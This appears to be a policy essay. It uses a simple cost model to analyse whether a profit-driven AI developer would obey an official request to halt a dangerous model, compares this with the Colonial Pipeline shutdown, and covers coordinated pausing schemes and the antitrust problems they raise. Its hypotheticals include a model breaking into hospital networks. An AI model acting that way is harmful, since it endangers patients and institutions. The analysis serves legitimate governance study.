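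Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much outside pressure a shutdown would need. Suppose officials ask a company to stop something dangerous, and the company cares only about its own money. It will stop if

p·s·L + q·F + R ≥ C

The symbols stand for the following:

- *p* is the chance that the danger is real.
- *L* is the harm, in dollars, that stopping would avoid if the danger is real.
- *s* is the share of that harm that the company itself would bear, through damage to its property, lawsuits or lost business.
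- *q* is the chance that the government penalizes the company for refusing, and *F* is the size of the penalty, so *q·F* is the expected penalty.
- *R* is what the company's reputation gains if it stops.
- *C* is what stopping costs the company.

Society's calculation is different because it includes all of the harm. Stopping is worthwhile for the public if *p·L* is greater than the cost of stopping to everyone affected.

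Suppose an AI developer earns $50 billion a year from one model. Switching the model off for seven days would cost it about $960 million in revenue. Its true loss could be smaller, because it would save on electricity, or larger, because some customers would demand compensation. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the model will do $20 billion of damage that the halt would prevent, and that the developer would pay for 2% of that damage.

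The halt saves society an expected $2 billion (10% of $20 billion), about twice the lost revenue. But the developer saves only 2% of that, or $40 million. Without a penalty for continuing or a gain in reputation from stopping, the developer would lose $920 million on average by halting.

Better evidence wouldn't change the developer's decision. Even if the damage were certain, stopping would save the developer only $400 million, less than half of what stopping would cost. Officials who plan to persuade a reluctant company with proof are assuming that it cares about other people's losses or fears something besides the damage itself.

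An expected penalty of $920 million would close the gap. The actual penalty would have to be $1.84 billion if the developer thought it had a 50% chance of being punished, or about $1.02 billion if it thought the chance was 90%. The maximum fine for disobeying an order under the Defense Production Act is $10,000, which this developer earns in about six seconds.

A legal requirement can make an AI developer withdraw a product. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, so they don't give the government a general power to shut off a model that misbehaves in the United States. Still, Anthropic lost weeks of sales of those models, a much larger sacrifice than pausing research.

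The length of the halt also matters a lot. The imaginary developer loses about $5.7 million an hour, so its own expected saving of $40 million would cover roughly seven hours. It might agree to switch the model off overnight while engineers look for the fault, but it would refuse to do so for a week. The developer gets that saving only if a short halt is enough to prevent the damage. Still, officials have a reason to ask for a few hours first and argue for a longer halt while the model is off.

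### The same sum for Colonial

Colonial, by contrast, had a financial reason to shut its pipeline, mainly because it would have borne most of the cost of an accident itself. The pipeline would normally have carried about 550 million gallons during the shutdown. If Colonial earned four cents a gallon, it lost about $22 million. If hackers in the control system could have caused a $1 billion accident and Colonial would have paid for 80% of it, the accident would have cost the company $800 million.

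| | AI developer | Colonial |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the halt | 7 days | 5.5 days |
| Cost to the company (*C*) | $960 million | $22 million |
| Chance the danger is real (*p*) | 10% | 10% |
| Harm avoided (*L*) | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Company's share (*s*) | 2% | 80% |
| Expected saving to society (*p·L*) | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Expected saving to the company (*p·s·L*) | $40 million | $80 million |
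| Does it stop without a penalty? | No, $920 million short | Yes, with $58 million to spare |

Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, thought that even a 1% chance of an infected control system justified stopping. On these figures he was right about the first day, because a 1% chance makes the company's expected saving $8 million, twice what it loses in a day. The same chance wouldn't have justified stopping for five and a half days, which fits the evidence that damage to the business systems prolonged the shutdown.

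If Colonial had expected to bear only 2% of the accident's cost, a 10% chance of the accident would have meant an expected loss of $2 million, or half a day's fees. A purely self-interested company would have kept pumping if it thought a halt might last a day.

The sum also leaves out the harm that stopping does to other people. Colonial didn't pay for the hours that drivers spent in line for gasoline, and an AI developer wouldn't bear all the harm to a hospital that suddenly lost a model it relied on. A company that ignores this harm may stop too readily to protect itself. Officials should estimate the harm before they ask for a shutdown, especially a long one.

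### What the sum leaves out

Some people who run companies will give up money to do what they think is right. Anthropic lost its defense work in 2026 rather than drop its limits on how the military could use its models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A chief executive with a strong conscience could make the developer in the example stop for a week, but officials can't know beforehand whether they will be dealing with one.

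Employees can press a reluctant chief executive to stop. AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, so losing a team might cost more than a week's revenue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" by late July. It asked Washington to support an international system that could slow AI development. But the petition was addressed to the government rather than to employers, and signing it is much easier than resigning. Staff who own shares in their employer may also lose money if it stops.

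The law can change *s* through *liability*. If courts made the imaginary developer pay for 48% of the damage instead of 2%, its expected saving would match the $960 million cost of stopping, and officials would not need a penalty. But victims may not be able to prove which model hurt them, and lawsuits take years. A company also can't pay more than it has, so the threat of a $200 billion judgment may deter it no more than the threat of bankruptcy.

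The sum also treats *p* as known, but the evidence may be in doubt. Officials might say 10% while the developer's engineers say 1%. The engineers know the system better, but they may also be defending their own work. If the developer bears little of the harm, this disagreement hardly affects its decision, as the example showed. Doubt does more to weaken the penalty, because a company that expects a judge to find its refusal reasonable will treat *q* as small, however large the fine. King and Lenox concluded from the chemical industry that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can investigate a company's conduct and have no stake in excusing it.

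Executives' interests can also differ from their company's. An executive whose bonus depends on this quarter's sales may keep a model running when stopping would be better for the company. The threat of prison under the Defense Production Act might worry that executive far more than the fine.

### Rivals make stopping more expensive

So far the example has assumed that the developer gets all its customers back after a week. If competitors keep selling, some won't return. Suppose 2% of the developer's business moves to a rival for a year. That adds $1 billion to the cost of stopping and raises the expected penalty needed to close the gap from $920 million to $1.92 billion. The rival gains that extra billion, so it isn't a loss to society, but the developer will count all of it when deciding whether to stop.

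Rivals can also reduce the benefit of stopping. Switching off a model that is breaking into hospitals helps regardless of what other companies do. But if the worry is the next generation of models, Anthropic's argument against pausing alone applies, and Axios described a growing consensus among AI's builders that no lab could risk slowing down alone. The argument suits a company that would rather not stop, but it could still be right. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 barely test the argument, because the company's products stayed on sale.

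### Coordinated pausing

If several developers paused together, none would lose customers to the others. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to arrange this. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarizes it in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it further. The developer also pauses work on similar models, stops releasing them and holds back related research.
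3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar models.
4. The developers investigate the danger and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose a test finds that one company's new model can break into hospital networks without help, and the company's two closest competitors have models nearly as capable. If all three pause, the first company has less reason to hide the result or rush a repair, because nobody is overtaking it.

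The scheme would be difficult to run. Someone has to decide which models are "similar", and a company that is behind will want a broad definition when the leader fails a test. Each company also has to trust that the others have stopped, even though training happens inside private data centers. The scheme suits a danger that builds over weeks better than one that has to be stopped within hours.

### The antitrust problem

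An agreement among competitors to pause may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds whatever the companies' reasons, including agreements to limit output, and a promise not to release new models looks a lot like one of those.

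Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their scheme, and Felstead found that the legal risk varies widely between them.

| Version | How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract with one another | High; a court might condemn it automatically |
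| Mutual auditor | Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None for companies that comply |

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a pause is more likely to hold if companies make firm commitments, check on each other and punish cheating, but that these same features help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

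Companies might not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds either. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A judge might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that, since a losing defendant pays three times the damages it caused.

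Antitrust law gives a developer no reason to keep its own dangerous model running, because a company that decides by itself to switch off a model has made no agreement with anyone. It can also warn competitors about an attack, because the 2015 sharing law protects exchanges of cyber threat information. Antitrust law becomes a problem when a company will stop only if its rivals promise to stop too. Anthropic said in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

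### Guidance, an exemption and a lawsuit

Companies lost their main official guide to these questions in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. On 23 February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance, according to the Justice Department. They later extended the deadline to 21 May, the law firm Pillsbury reported.

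On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and asking the government to permit it. Three days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson, who was giving a personal opinion, thought the combination would protect today's leading companies from new competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption.

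The suspicion is reasonable. If the four largest developers agreed to release new models less often, they could spend less on research and keep charging the same prices. Outsiders would have trouble telling that agreement from a sincere safety pact.

On 18 September, within a week of the essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). Their main evidence was that leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the day the essay appeared. The subscribers said that each company was free to slow down on its own, but that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

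The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, since the Supreme Court has held that companies don't break this law merely by acting similarly. But even a weak case costs money to defend, and it gives lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a pause. That legal risk adds to *C* in the stopping condition for any company that tries to coordinate.

Neither Congress nor the agencies had granted an exemption by mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most of them opposed an exemption, and one said industries had long used safety as a pretext for rules that reduced competition. But many wanted the agencies to explain what companies may do. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge its plan. A letter could reassure a developer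 about federal enforcement, but it wouldn't stop state attorneys general or customers from suing.

The antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law may leave companies more room to coordinate than the argument over an exemption suggests. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives those that follow them a defense against antitrust suits. Unlike most of the act, this part has no expiry date. The government used it in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. For an AI pause, the attorney general would have to find that the companies couldn't achieve the same purpose with less harm to competition. An administration that dismisses the companies' request as "moat-digging" may be slow to make that finding, so anyone who wants an agreement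 ready for an emergency would have to start negotiating well before one.
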